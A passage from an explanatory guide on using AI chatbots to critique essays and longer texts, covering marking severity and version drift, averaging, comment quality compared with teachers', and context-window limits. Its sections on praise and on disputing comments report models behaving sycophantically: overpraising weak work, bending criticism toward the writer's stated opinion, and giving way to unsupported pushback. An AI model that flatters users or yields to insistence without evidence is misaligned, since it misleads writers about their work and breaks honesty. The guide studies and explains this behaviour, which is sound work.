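| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the harshest model were 219 points apart. On average, an essay that got 700 from a human would get about 730 from Llama 3.3 and 511 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The correlations don't show this gap, because they measure only whether a model gives higher marks to the essays that humans also marked higher. Taking 189 points off every essay would not change a model's correlation. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and the harshest model was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

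The human marks for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites that published no information about their markers, so it is uncertain how far each model's marks are from those of human markers. The 219-point gap between models does not depend on the human marks. A model's severity also depends partly on how the marking instructions are worded. When Sunkavalli rephrased them, the order of the models from lenient to harsh stayed much the same in Portuguese (0.89, where 1 is an identical order) but changed a good deal in English (0.56).

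Every change of version shifted the marks, and not always in the same direction:

| Change of version | Effect on the average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a student improves an essay by 100 points while the chatbot moves from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the mark will still fall by about 33 points, and the student may undo good changes. Marking an old, unchanged essay again can reveal such a shift, but one essay is a weak test because marks also vary by chance. Sunkavalli could usually detect four of the five shifts with 20 essays, but the smallest needed about 100 essays.

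Two of the registered predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected updates to change a model's severity but not its agreement with human marks, yet agreement also clearly changed in four of the five cases. The other failed prediction was that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with humans, which it did not demonstrably do.

The audit also tested for halo, where one overall impression influences the marks for separate criteria. For example, an examiner who likes an essay's argument may mark its grammar generously too. Sunkavalli removed the differences that an essay's general quality and the difficulty of each criterion could explain, and found that the remaining differences were still correlated across criteria, at 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the model. It is unclear whether models show more halo than people do. The registered comparison suggested that they might, but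 a later one, in which models and humans marked the same English essays, suggested the opposite.

In a further test, six of the cheaper models marked each criterion in a separate request. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Sunkavalli added this test after registration and used only 125 essays, so it is weaker evidence than the figures on severity.

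### What averaging can and cannot repair

A writer who gets different marks from the same chatbot may decide to ask several times and take the average. This reduces the random part of the error. If single marks have a standard deviation of s, the average of n marks has a standard deviation of s/√n. But if the model also marks b points too low every time, the average is b points too low as well. The typical total error is

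√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose a chatbot's marks average 60 points too low on a 1,000-point scale, with a random spread of 30. A single mark has a typical error of 67 points. Averaging nine marks cuts the random spread to 10, but the typical error is still 61, and more runs cannot bring it below 60. The average is almost as inaccurate as a single mark, but it looks more trustworthy because it hardly changes when the writer repeats the exercise.

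Sunkavalli's results follow this pattern. The random spread between runs was about 43 points on average, and averaging nine runs would reduce it to 14. Averaging would not change Claude Sonnet 4.6's 189 points, or each model's tendency to mark particular essays higher or lower than its general severity would predict, which added a spread of about 59 points. Most of the models were already consistent enough after one run, but on three of the four sets of English essays, even the most accurate model's error was larger than the typical difference between two trained markers. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) found similar results when models assessed published papers. Ten runs agreed well, but a majority vote beat a single run in only 14 of 64 set-ups, with an average gain in accuracy of less than 0.003.

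Asking several different models also solves only part of the problem. Eleven of the twelve models in the audit marked the Portuguese essays lower than humans did, and the average of all twelve was still 88 points too low. A better remedy is to have the model mark some essays that humans have already marked and correct for the difference. With ten such essays, which few writers have, the typical error fell from 191 to 167 points, and with 100 it fell to 160. The correction removes most of the general severity but not the disagreements about individual essays, so the corrected mark is still rough.

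Repeating a request helps more when the writer wants comments, because each reply can add new ones. In the example with 20 faults, one reply named eight and two replies together named about 13. Wrong comments also add up, so someone still has to check each comment against the text.

### How versions change the comments

Sunkavalli's models were limited to 100 tokens per reply and gave marks without comments, and most of them are now several versions old. Guo's experiment had neither limitation, although it used research papers instead of essays. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the papers in the main sample favourably. The share was 46% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Opus 4.8, 17% for Opus 5 and 12% for Opus 5.5, released in September. On a larger random sample of 183 papers, the share fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5, and Opus 5.5 rated no paper higher than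 Opus 4.6 did. Telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted did not eliminate the difference.

Opus 5.5 could be finding more faults than Opus 4.6, or it could be giving lower ratings for the same faults. To separate these, Guo removed all ratings and verdicts from the reviews and had both versions rate both sets of comments without seeing the papers. Averaged over the two versions, the share of papers whose comments were rated favourably was 35 percentage points lower for Opus 5.5's comments than for Opus 4.6's. The gap was the same when a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated the comments. Much of the change was therefore in the comments themselves.

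After a neutral rewrite, Opus 5.5's comments listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6's. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these points against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's. Most of the extra criticism therefore had some basis, at least in another model's judgement. It may still be unimportant, so a writer who gets 27 points instead of 12 has to decide which ones matter.

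The subjects of the comments also varied by model. Opus 4.6 commented on a paper's novelty in 18% of its reviews, and later Claude models did so in 46% to 83%. GPT models wrote that claims went beyond the evidence in 50% to 79% of reviews, while Gemini models did so in 17% to 33%. If the models review essays similarly, ChatGPT is more likely than Gemini to criticize the writer who turned "may improve attendance" into "improves attendance".

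Models from different companies also make similar criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. They recorded 28 cases in which three models made such similar criticisms of a paper that the second and third added little. A second chatbot's agreement with a criticism is therefore weaker evidence than a second person's, because the two models may share blind spots.

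Changing the model version affected verdicts on papers more than comparisons between them. When Guo asked Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 how each of 57 papers ranked among all submissions, their answers had a correlation of 0.73, although their shares of favourable ratings differed by 44 percentage points. Asking which of two introductions is better is therefore probably safer than asking how good one introduction is, unless the two are nearly identical.

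A chatbot's mark may not reflect its own comments. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found that a model generally gave higher marks to the essays it praised more. But *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed five numbers in each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. AI reviewers quoted the wrong numbers in their comments, yet lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. When the researchers removed the experiments and every table, Claude Opus took off about 6 points and Claude Haiku none. The two results are compatible because a weak essay attracts more criticism and a lower mark than a strong one, while a single serious error in an otherwise good text hardly affects the mark. Correcting such an error is therefore unlikely to raise the score much, and a writer who looks only at the score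 may never notice the error.

### Praise, and the writer's own opinion

Writers often reveal what they hope to hear when they ask for feedback, and a chatbot may comment differently on the same text if told "I'm really proud of this essay" rather than "I think this essay is a mess". Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues introduced a test for sycophancy in feedback that compares how positive a model's replies are when only the user's stated attitude changes. Theirs is one of several early studies in which models shifted towards the user's view.

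Current models still praise too easily. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) gave four models short contributions from imaginary users, including answers to chemistry questions, moral arguments and impressive-sounding nonsense. They estimated how much praise each contribution deserved, given its quality and what could be expected of the user, and counted the replies that gave more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of its replies about chemistry but 41.9% of those about moral arguments. On moral arguments, GPT-5.4 overpraised in 53.9% of replies and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7%. In one case, Claude told a user that a shallow justification was an answer "most people would not arrive at naturally".

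Essays are more like moral arguments than chemistry questions, because they rarely have one right answer to measure them against. The models' praise was a poor guide to quality. The strongest group of contributions deserved about 200 times as much praise as the weakest, but GPT-5.4 gave it only about four times as much. When the researchers added "What do you think?" to the same contributions, the rate of excessive praise rose from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 30B.

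What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers' own judgements (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A friendly tone can also look like flattery when it isn't. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite critical replies to people seeking moral advice so that the replies acknowledged the other person's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten replies scored much higher on common measures of sycophancy. Isley and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a bad poem. A reply can show understanding for the user's view and still call the poem flawed. It becomes sycophantic if the judgement changes to "excellent" because the user likes the poem.

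A change in the criticism does more damage than added praise, which a writer can easily skip. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had models review 98 pieces of health research, once without guidance and once with a score that human experts had agreed on. The models did not simply copy the score, but where it corrected their own, the evidence in the review changed too. The change was usually for the better because the scores came from experts. But a writer who mentions that a tutor gave the essay a high mark sends a similar signal, and may get reasons that support the mark even if the tutor was wrong.

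The simplest precaution is for writers to ask for criticism before giving their own opinion of the draft. Isley and colleagues found that models could be considerate without yielding to the user's opinion if they first reached a judgement and only then adjusted the tone.

### Disputing a comment

A chatbot may also change its criticism when the writer disagrees with it. Users complain that ChatGPT accepts their corrections, right or wrong, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI referees gave way to confident replies that contained no evidence. Human reviewers also change their scores after authors reply, but *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that they were more likely to raise them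 if the reply offered evidence than if it was vague.

A chatbot should sometimes revise its criticism, because it may have misread a sentence or missed a study that the writer knows about. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that giving in to a user's mistake is a by-product of this useful ability. They say the model is right to take new information into account, but gives an unsupported assertion too much weight.

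Researchers used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's response to a challenge depends on who makes it. After recording the model's answer, they added a claim that a different answer was correct and varied the claim's source. In half of the cases the model had been right and the claim was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggested answer in 21% of cases when it came from the user, and in 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the well-supported corrections. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of those, along with most of the unsupported ones. Ideally, a model would rarely adopt an answer because the user suggested it and would usually adopt one from a trustworthy source, but neither model came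 close to doing both.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic therefore has a drawback. In the same experiments, such instructions made models less likely to follow the user, but also less likely to follow trustworthy sources. The models also didn't seem to be trying to please the user, since they followed the user's false claims about as often when told that the user would never see the answer. Factual questions are simpler than essays, where the writer and the chatbot may both have a point, so the percentages will not carry over directly.

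Shapira and colleagues judge a changed answer by the support available at the time, and a writer can do the same. Suppose the chatbot correctly comments that Osei and Harland did not measure exam marks. If the writer replies, "No, I'm sure the study supports this," the chatbot should stand by its comment because the reply adds no evidence about the study. A quoted passage from a second article that did measure marks would be a good reason for the chatbot to withdraw the comment and suggest citing that article instead.

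When it is unclear whether the chatbot withdrew a comment because of new evidence or because the writer insisted, the writer can ask exactly what changed its assessment and look for that in the draft or the source. The writer can also start a new conversation and supply the draft and the new evidence, but not the objection. If the comment comes back, the evidence had not resolved it, and the chatbot probably withdrew it more because the writer insisted. If the comment doesn't come back, that may still be chance. A comment that appears in 60% of replies to the same request will be missing from any one reply 40% of the time, but from three in a row only about 6% of the time.

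## How the criticism compares with that of teachers

A comment that a chatbot repeats in every reply may still be trivial or wrong. Teachers usually notice more in a draft than they mention, and choose the points they think will help the student most. One way to find out whether a chatbot chooses well is to compare its comments with a teacher's on the same draft.

### Matching comments one by one

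*SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) collects 564 drafts by 155 students from nine classes in a university English department, with 8,240 instructor annotations. Of these, 5,684 concern particular passages, about ten per draft, and the rest are overall comments and scores. The instructors mostly reacted to ideas and asked questions, and seldom corrected surface errors.

The researchers then built a measure that compares feedback one comment at a time. A program splits the feedback into single comments, so that "well written, but try to make it more concise" becomes two. A model scores how similar each machine comment is to each instructor comment, from 0 to 4. Two comments score 4 if they amount to the same advice and 3 if they differ only in a detail. They score 2 if they share one important point but not another, 1 if they are merely of the same general kind (both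 praise, for instance), and 0 if they are unrelated or contradictory. The program then pairs the comments one to one so that the total similarity, S, is as high as possible:

precision = S / (4 × number of model comments)

recall = S / (4 × number of instructor comments)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision measures how much of the model's feedback matches the instructor's, and recall measures how much of the instructor's feedback the model reproduces. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

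For example, an instructor might write "How would the extra sleep affect exam marks?" and "The 25 minutes is a striking detail" on the school essay's paragraph about Osei and Harland's sleep study. A chatbot limited to one comment might write "Explain how this study supports your argument." This is a more general version of the instructor's question, so it scores 3. Precision is 3/4 (0.75), recall is 3/8 (0.38), and F1 is 0.50.

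Without the limit, the chatbot adds four more comments:

| Chatbot's comment | Similarity to the question about marks | Similarity to the praise |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how this study supports your argument. | **3** | 0 |
| Your opening sentence is clear. | 0 | **1** |
| Define "sleep debt". | 1 | 0 |
| Vary the length of your sentences. | 0 | 0 |
| Add a comma after "However". | 0 | 0 |

The best pairing, in bold, gives a total of 4. The request for a definition adds nothing to the total, because the question about marks already has a better match. Recall rises to 4/8, or 0.50, but precision drops to 4/20, or 0.20, and F1 to 0.29.

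Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues tested five models on 3,499 paragraphs, using 74 combinations of model and request. No combination had an F1 above 0.4. When asked for the single most important point in each paragraph, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 0.38, a recall of 0.27 and an F1 of 0.32. When the request left the number of comments open, the model made about five per paragraph, but recall rose only to 0.29 and F1 fell to 0.14.

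That steep fall occurred with one version of the request, which listed types of feedback such as praise, clarification and mistakes. Other versions did much better:

| Request to GPT-5.1 | F1, one comment per paragraph | F1, number left open | Comments made, number left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of feedback types | 0.316 | 0.136 | 17,739 |
| No list | 0.296 | 0.253 | 6,764 |
| List and five sample comments | 0.307 | 0.285 | 4,371 |
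| Five sample comments, no list | 0.302 | 0.305 | 5,560 |

The model may have tried to write something for every item on the list. When it was given samples of real instructors' comments, it stayed brief even without a limit, and it then did little or no worse. So the damage comes from the number of comments, and a request without a limit doesn't always produce too many.

### What a score of 0.4 means

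It is hard to know whether 0.4 is low, because Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues do not report how well a second instructor's comments would match the first's. Their two annotators' similarity scores had a correlation of 0.76, which shows that people can apply the scale consistently but not that two instructors would make the same comments. A writing expert also ranked sets of model feedback in much the same order as their F1 scores, but the expert was comparing the feedback with the instructor's comments, so this check has the same limitation.

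The one-comment limit also lowers the score. The published totals imply about 5,400 instructor comments on the 3,499 paragraphs. GPT-5.1 made 3,892, so its recall could not have exceeded about 0.73 even if every comment had matched perfectly. Its precision corresponds to an average similarity of 1.5 out of 4, so a typical comment had something in common with the instructor's, but less than one important point.

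Three of the five models were also far smaller than those behind today's chatbots, and GPT-5.1 is now about a year old. Newer models may do better, though size alone made little difference among the best models tested. GPT-5.1 barely beat Qwen2.5-72B, an older and freely available model. The test was easier than reviewing a whole essay in one respect, because the models didn't have to decide which paragraphs to leave alone. They usually had the whole essay for context but only had to comment on paragraphs where an instructor had, and the instructors had left more than half of all paragraphs without a comment.

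The closest evidence on how much two writing instructors would agree comes from scientific peer review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that an AI reviewer made 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as another human reviewer (25.8%). These percentages come from a different measure and different texts, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-5.1's recall. But if writing instructors differ as much as scientists do, even an excellent second instructor would get a low F1.

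A comment can also be right even if the instructor didn't make it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 commented on students' project proposals. A human assessor approved 90% of GPT-4's comments on aspects of a proposal that the instructor hadn't mentioned. The measure in *SEFORA* would give most of those comments no credit.

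F1 is therefore better evidence of a model's priorities than of its accuracy. Priorities still matter to a writer with little time to revise. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues argue that surplus comments overwhelm students and can do harm, but they base this on earlier research and did not test it on students.

### What teachers and models choose to comment on

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026), by the same research group, examines what the comments were about. The researchers took 1,966 paragraphs from the collection, each with one teacher comment, and had six models comment on them. They told the models which draft each paragraph came from and, for later drafts, what feedback the student had already received. The table compares the comments of a composition course's instructor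 with those of Gemini 2 Flash, by main focus.

| Focus | Instructor: first draft | Instructor: revision | Instructor: final draft | Gemini: first draft | Gemini: revision | Gemini: final draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 27% | 38% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Requirements of the assignment | 29% | 17% | 7% | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| More detail | 24% | 8% | 1% | 53% | 65% | 48% |
| Clarification | 8% | 13% | 3% | 9% | 9% | 11% |
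| Mistakes | 11% | 24% | 3% | 27% | 12% | 34% |

The instructor focused first on the assignment and the content, gave more attention to mistakes at the revision stage, and mostly praised the final draft. Gemini kept asking for more detail through the final draft. None of the six models devoted more than 0.2% of its comments to praise at any stage. The instructor also praised stronger essays more often than weaker ones (42% of comments versus 27%), which no model did.

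Praising final drafts is one instructor's habit, and the final-draft figures come from 99 paragraphs in 23 essays. The instructor may have praised these drafts because nobody was going to revise them again. A writer who still wants to improve a last draft might prefer Gemini's comments. All six models are now old. Their lack of praise contrasts with the way chatbots flatter users who describe their own ideas. The task may explain the difference, since these models were playing a teacher and had no user hoping for approval.

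Praise helps a writer when it identifies what not to change. Chen and colleagues observed some students change the correct parts of an answer when they learned only that it was wrong.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compares feedback on school essays from newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 3,021 comments by a different group of 61 experienced teachers. Mechanical fixes, which need no judgement from the student, appeared in 48% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models'. Direct corrections appeared in 25% of the teachers' comments and 56% of the models', and requests to write more in 18% and 28%. The models' feedback rarely included prompts to weigh the effect of a passage or to connect two parts of the essay, such as "This seems to contradict your earlier point. How can both be true?"

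The models' comments on the same assignment were also 27% to 50% more similar to each other than teachers' comments were, on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. With quotations and suggested wording removed, the gap grew to between 48% and 59%. When the researchers asked the models for 20 varied responses at a time, the vocabulary widened but the kinds of comment hardly changed.

Part of that gap is probably because 61 teachers will write more varied comments as a group than any one of them would, and a student normally has one teacher. The number of teachers doesn't affect the shares of corrections and mechanical fixes, which are averages over all comments, but those shares do depend on which teachers the researchers choose. Nearly half of these schoolteachers' comments were requests for mechanical fixes, while the university instructors in *SEFORA* rarely addressed mechanics.

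*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found a similar difference in emphasis in reviews of 300 conference papers. The model and human reviews raised many of the same concerns, but complaints about missing comparisons with other methods were more common in the model reviews, and complaints about the computing power a method needs were more common in the human ones.

Before measuring variety, Tan and colleagues used three small AI models as judges to remove bad comments, and a larger model settled disagreements. All the feedback from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash counted as accurate and relevant, but only about 88% of the teachers' comments did. The researchers then read all 448 rejected human comments and found that many were valid. The judges had penalised friendly remarks, such as one praising a student for staying in contact with the library, and terse corrections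 such as "comma after to". They had also rejected comments about contradictions that showed up only in the full essay, even though they had been given it along with the excerpt. Some of the rejected comments were useless to a student, such as "same comment as earlier".

The judges also made the opposite mistake, accepting complaints that something was missing when it was elsewhere in the essay. The two models' perfect scores are therefore poor evidence that their comments were better than the teachers'. A writer who asks a second chatbot to check the first one's comments may run into the same bias.

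### Where models do as well or better

Human judges have also rated model feedback highly. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants comment on 90 short answers in which students explained what a piece of code does. Three researchers scored the feedback out of 10 without knowing who had written it. Feedback could earn two points each for acknowledging what was right, identifying an error, giving useful guidance, not revealing the answer and speaking naturally to the student. The model's feedback scored 8 or more in 79% of cases, compared with 62% for the assistants' feedback.

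The model averaged 8.5, and the assistants ranged from 6.0 to 9.6. Two assistants scored higher than the model, so a student with the best assistant would have been better off, but a student with an average one would not. The blind human scores matter because o1 rated its own feedback higher than the researchers did. However, the task was much narrower than reviewing an essay, because each question came with sample correct answers, which an essay doesn't have.

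Chen and colleagues summarise an older comparison of feedback on 200 school essays. Sixteen trained educators gave more accurate feedback than GPT-3.5, with clearer directions, better priorities and a more supportive tone, while GPT-3.5 kept more closely to the marking criteria. The differences were modest even with GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind current models.

A newer model scored higher than experts at reviewing research papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms for whether they were correct, important and backed by evidence. On the three combined, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers'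 criticisms were ones no human had raised.

The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained almost nine on average. Having to choose which criticisms to make may have helped the models, as it did in *SEFORA*. Even so, one of their main weaknesses was exaggerating minor issues. Pairs of AI reviewers had 21% of their points in common, compared with 3% for pairs of humans.

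Ratings of feedback don't show whether it improves the writing. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested that with 354 economics students. For one assignment, half of the students received comments from teaching assistants working alone, and the other half from assistants who could accept, edit or dismiss AI suggestions. The groups swapped for the second assignment. Students whose assistants had AI suggestions wrote better revisions, by half a standard deviation, which would move an average student to about the 70th percentile. The gain was larger when the assistants accepted more of the suggestions. Scores on a later test of the material did not differ.

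This is strong evidence that model comments can help, but only after someone who knows the subject has sorted them. The suggestions also followed detailed criteria that the instructors had refined over time. A writer working alone with a chatbot has to sort the comments without help. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students who didn't know the source of the comments on their academic writing rejected more than 40% of those from AI and fewer than 20% of those from their instructors.

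Students who use chatbots by themselves are mostly satisfied. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, analysed 2,988 judgements by Estonian students of AI feedback on their essays. The students found it helpful more often than not and unhelpful about a tenth of the time, though they called it unhelpful more often towards the end of the semester. In *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (2026), students liked a tool that used their own teacher's criteria, partly because its comments followed the order of the text and were easy to act on.

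In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) examined language corrections on more than 20,000 drafts by learners of English. They found that experienced teachers' ratings agreed poorly with the students' reactions, so a teacher can approve of a comment that doesn't help the student, or dislike one that does.

### Comments to ignore

Bloggers who tried an automatic reviewer on their own posts had mixed experiences. One reported that it had marked the post's main thesis as false, citing the arguments the post set out to rebut. In another case it seems to have confused the number of animals killed with the number alive at any one time. Someone who clicked through many of its warnings found that hardly any called for a change. Others found it useful for spotting confusing phrases and seeing how a reader might misunderstand them. The tool ran on an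 older model and checked posts in separate pieces, so it often lacked context, but chatbots in general make similar comments. A writer can recognise many of them without expert knowledge.

Some comments, such as "Add more evidence to strengthen your argument", would fit any essay. *FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) calls feedback specific if it refers explicitly to relevant parts of the essay. In an essay on school start times, "You say that attendance improved, but give no figures" meets that definition and gives the writer something to act on. A vague comment may still point to a real problem, so it is worth asking the chatbot once which sentence it applies to. If the answer is just as general, the writer can drop the comment.

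Other comments misquote the draft. The chatbot may object to the claim that later starts "improve attendance" when the essay has "may improve attendance". Comparing the quotation with the draft takes a few seconds and shows whether the writer made that claim.

Searching the essay also shows when a chatbot has asked for something already there, such as a definition of "sleep debt" on page two. But if the term first appears on page one, a human reader may be confused there too, and the writer should move the definition earlier.

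## Giving the chatbot a long document

If a chatbot asks for a definition that is already on page two of an essay, the model probably received that page and overlooked the definition. With a thesis or a novel, a chatbot may also miss something because the text is longer than the context window, or because the product passed only some passages of the uploaded file to the model. These problems look the same to the user but have different remedies.

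### Whether the text fits

A subscription often comes with a smaller context window than the model can handle. The ChatGPT figures below come from AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), which took them from OpenAI's plan table in September. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* The Gemini figure is less certain because it comes from SubChoice's *Context window guide*, on an undated comparison site.

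| Chatbot and plan | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, instant models | 27,000 |
| ChatGPT Go, Plus and Business, instant models | 54,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro and Enterprise, instant models | 128,000 |
| ChatGPT Go, Plus, Business and Enterprise, reasoning models | 256,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro, reasoning models | 400,000 |
| Claude, paid plans: Fable 5, Opus 4.6 to 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 | 500,000 |
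| Claude, paid plans: Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 |
| Gemini, Google AI Pro | up to 1,000,000 |

Programmers who pay OpenAI by the token can send GPT-6 Astra 1,050,000 tokens, about 20 times as much as a Plus subscriber can use with an instant model. Claude Opus 4.8 has a million-token window in the programming tool Claude Code but half of that in the ordinary chat. On free Claude plans, the window varies with demand, according to Anthropic's *What is the maximum prompt length?*

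By OpenAI's rule of thumb, an 80,000-word thesis is about 107,000 tokens and a 100,000-word novel is about 133,000. The essay on school start times and 30 source papers, each as long as the essay, total about 331,000. The thesis is too long for the context window of ChatGPT's instant models on Free and Plus, but it fits in the reasoning models' window. The essay with its sources fits only in the largest windows.

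The novel may not fit, because the window also has to hold the reply. For the GPT-5.5 generation, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described the 256,000 tokens as split equally, with 128,000 for input and 128,000 for output. If newer models split the window the same way, the novel is about 5,000 tokens too long.

A separate limit on input can matter even for an essay. In the same period, OpenAI listed a 27,000-token window for the free plan but a maximum input of about 12 pages. The 8,000-word school essay fills 16 pages at 500 words a page, so it could exceed the page limit while using less than half of the window.

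When a conversation fills its context window, ChatGPT may show the message "Context window full". On paid plans with code execution switched on, Claude usually summarises earlier messages instead, so the conversation can continue. However, a summary of chapter one may omit a sentence that chapter nine contradicts, and Claude may then miss the contradiction.

### Whether the whole text reaches the model

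A product can accept a file much longer than the context window by giving the model only parts of it. Claude's Projects feature, which keeps documents together for repeated use, works this way. Anthropic calls the method retrieval-augmented generation and says it loads only relevant content into the window.

Systems of this kind typically cut the documents into passages, compare each passage with the user's request, and give the model the closest matches. This works well for a question such as "What does the thesis say about sleep debt?", because the passages that discuss sleep debt resemble the question, but badly for "Is the argument consistent?" No passage closely resembles that question, so the system may select a few pages about consistency in sleep research and leave out the two chapters that contradict each other. The model then comments on the pages it received as confidently as if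 it had the whole thesis.

If the text is short enough for the window, pasting it into the message avoids the selection step.

### How a model uses a long text

Even when the whole text is in the window, the model may not use all of it equally. It produces each new token by drawing on the earlier ones through a calculation called attention. This calculation scores every earlier token for its relevance at that point, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the formula for token probabilities with T = 1, and mixes the information from the tokens in those proportions.

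Suppose one token scores 10 points more than all the others, which score the same. It gets 67% of the weight in the school essay, 17% in the thesis and only 6% in the essay with 30 papers, because the small weights of the many irrelevant tokens add up. Real models do this calculation many times in parallel and in successive layers, and they can learn to give relevant tokens higher scores, so the loss need not be this large. The example shows only why extra text can do harm even if it is irrelevant to the question.

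Finding one sentence is easier than finding a contradiction. The question "How many pupils did Osei and Harland follow?" shares several words with the sentence that answers it, so that sentence is likely to score highly. A request to find contradictions doesn't identify either of the two passages involved. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the text. An essay with 100 factual claims has 4,950 pairs that could conflict, and a thesis with 1,000 has 499,500.

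Following an argument is also harder because its claims can change from chapter to chapter. If chapter three limits a claim to pupils over 14 and chapter six extends it to younger ones, the model has to compare chapter eight with the claim as it stands after both changes. If it misses either change, it compares chapter eight with the wrong claim.

### Early tests

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, made the problem widely known. The models they tested answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle.

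Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells search software for AI products, so it has an interest in showing that long inputs cause problems, but it published its code and designed the tests carefully. Longer tests are often harder too, so to isolate the effect of length, the researchers kept the question and answer the same and added only irrelevant text.

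In one test, models had to answer the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The answer, to write every week, was hidden in a collection of essays or research papers. The test covered eight text lengths and eleven positions for the answer. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the wording of the answer was less similar to the question. Adding a similar sentence that didn't answer the question, such as one about the best tip from a college professor, lowered accuracy further. GPT models then tended to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude models more often replied that they could not find one.

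Two results were unexpected. The position of the answer made no notable difference in this test, and models did better when the researchers shuffled the surrounding sentences than when the text was coherent. Chroma doesn't explain either result. The second is a concern for writers because their chapters are normally coherent.

Another test used 306 questions about old conversations between a user and a chatbot. The models received either the full history, averaging 113,000 tokens, or an extract of about 300 tokens with only the relevant parts. All the models did much better with the extract. One question asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. With the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the dates weren't given.

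### Models from 2026

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 6,438 tasks, most at set lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. The basic tasks were finding items, combining scattered facts and following links in a network. The practical ones included answering questions from documents, understanding code and remembering conversations. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three of the strongest models and an older one.

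| Model | Basic tasks, up to 128,000 tokens | Basic tasks, up to 1 million | Practical tasks, up to 128,000 tokens | Practical tasks, up to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 65.7 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1 | 46.4 | 69.5 | 45.0 |

The "up to 1 million" scores are weighted averages over all the lengths, and about 82% of the weight falls on those above 128,000 tokens. Part of the decline also comes from missing text rather than poor attention, because the researchers cut out the middle of any text longer than a model's window. Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, and its overall score dropped from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, probably in large part because the cuts removed some of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts the full length, so its decline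 is better evidence that a model uses long texts unevenly.

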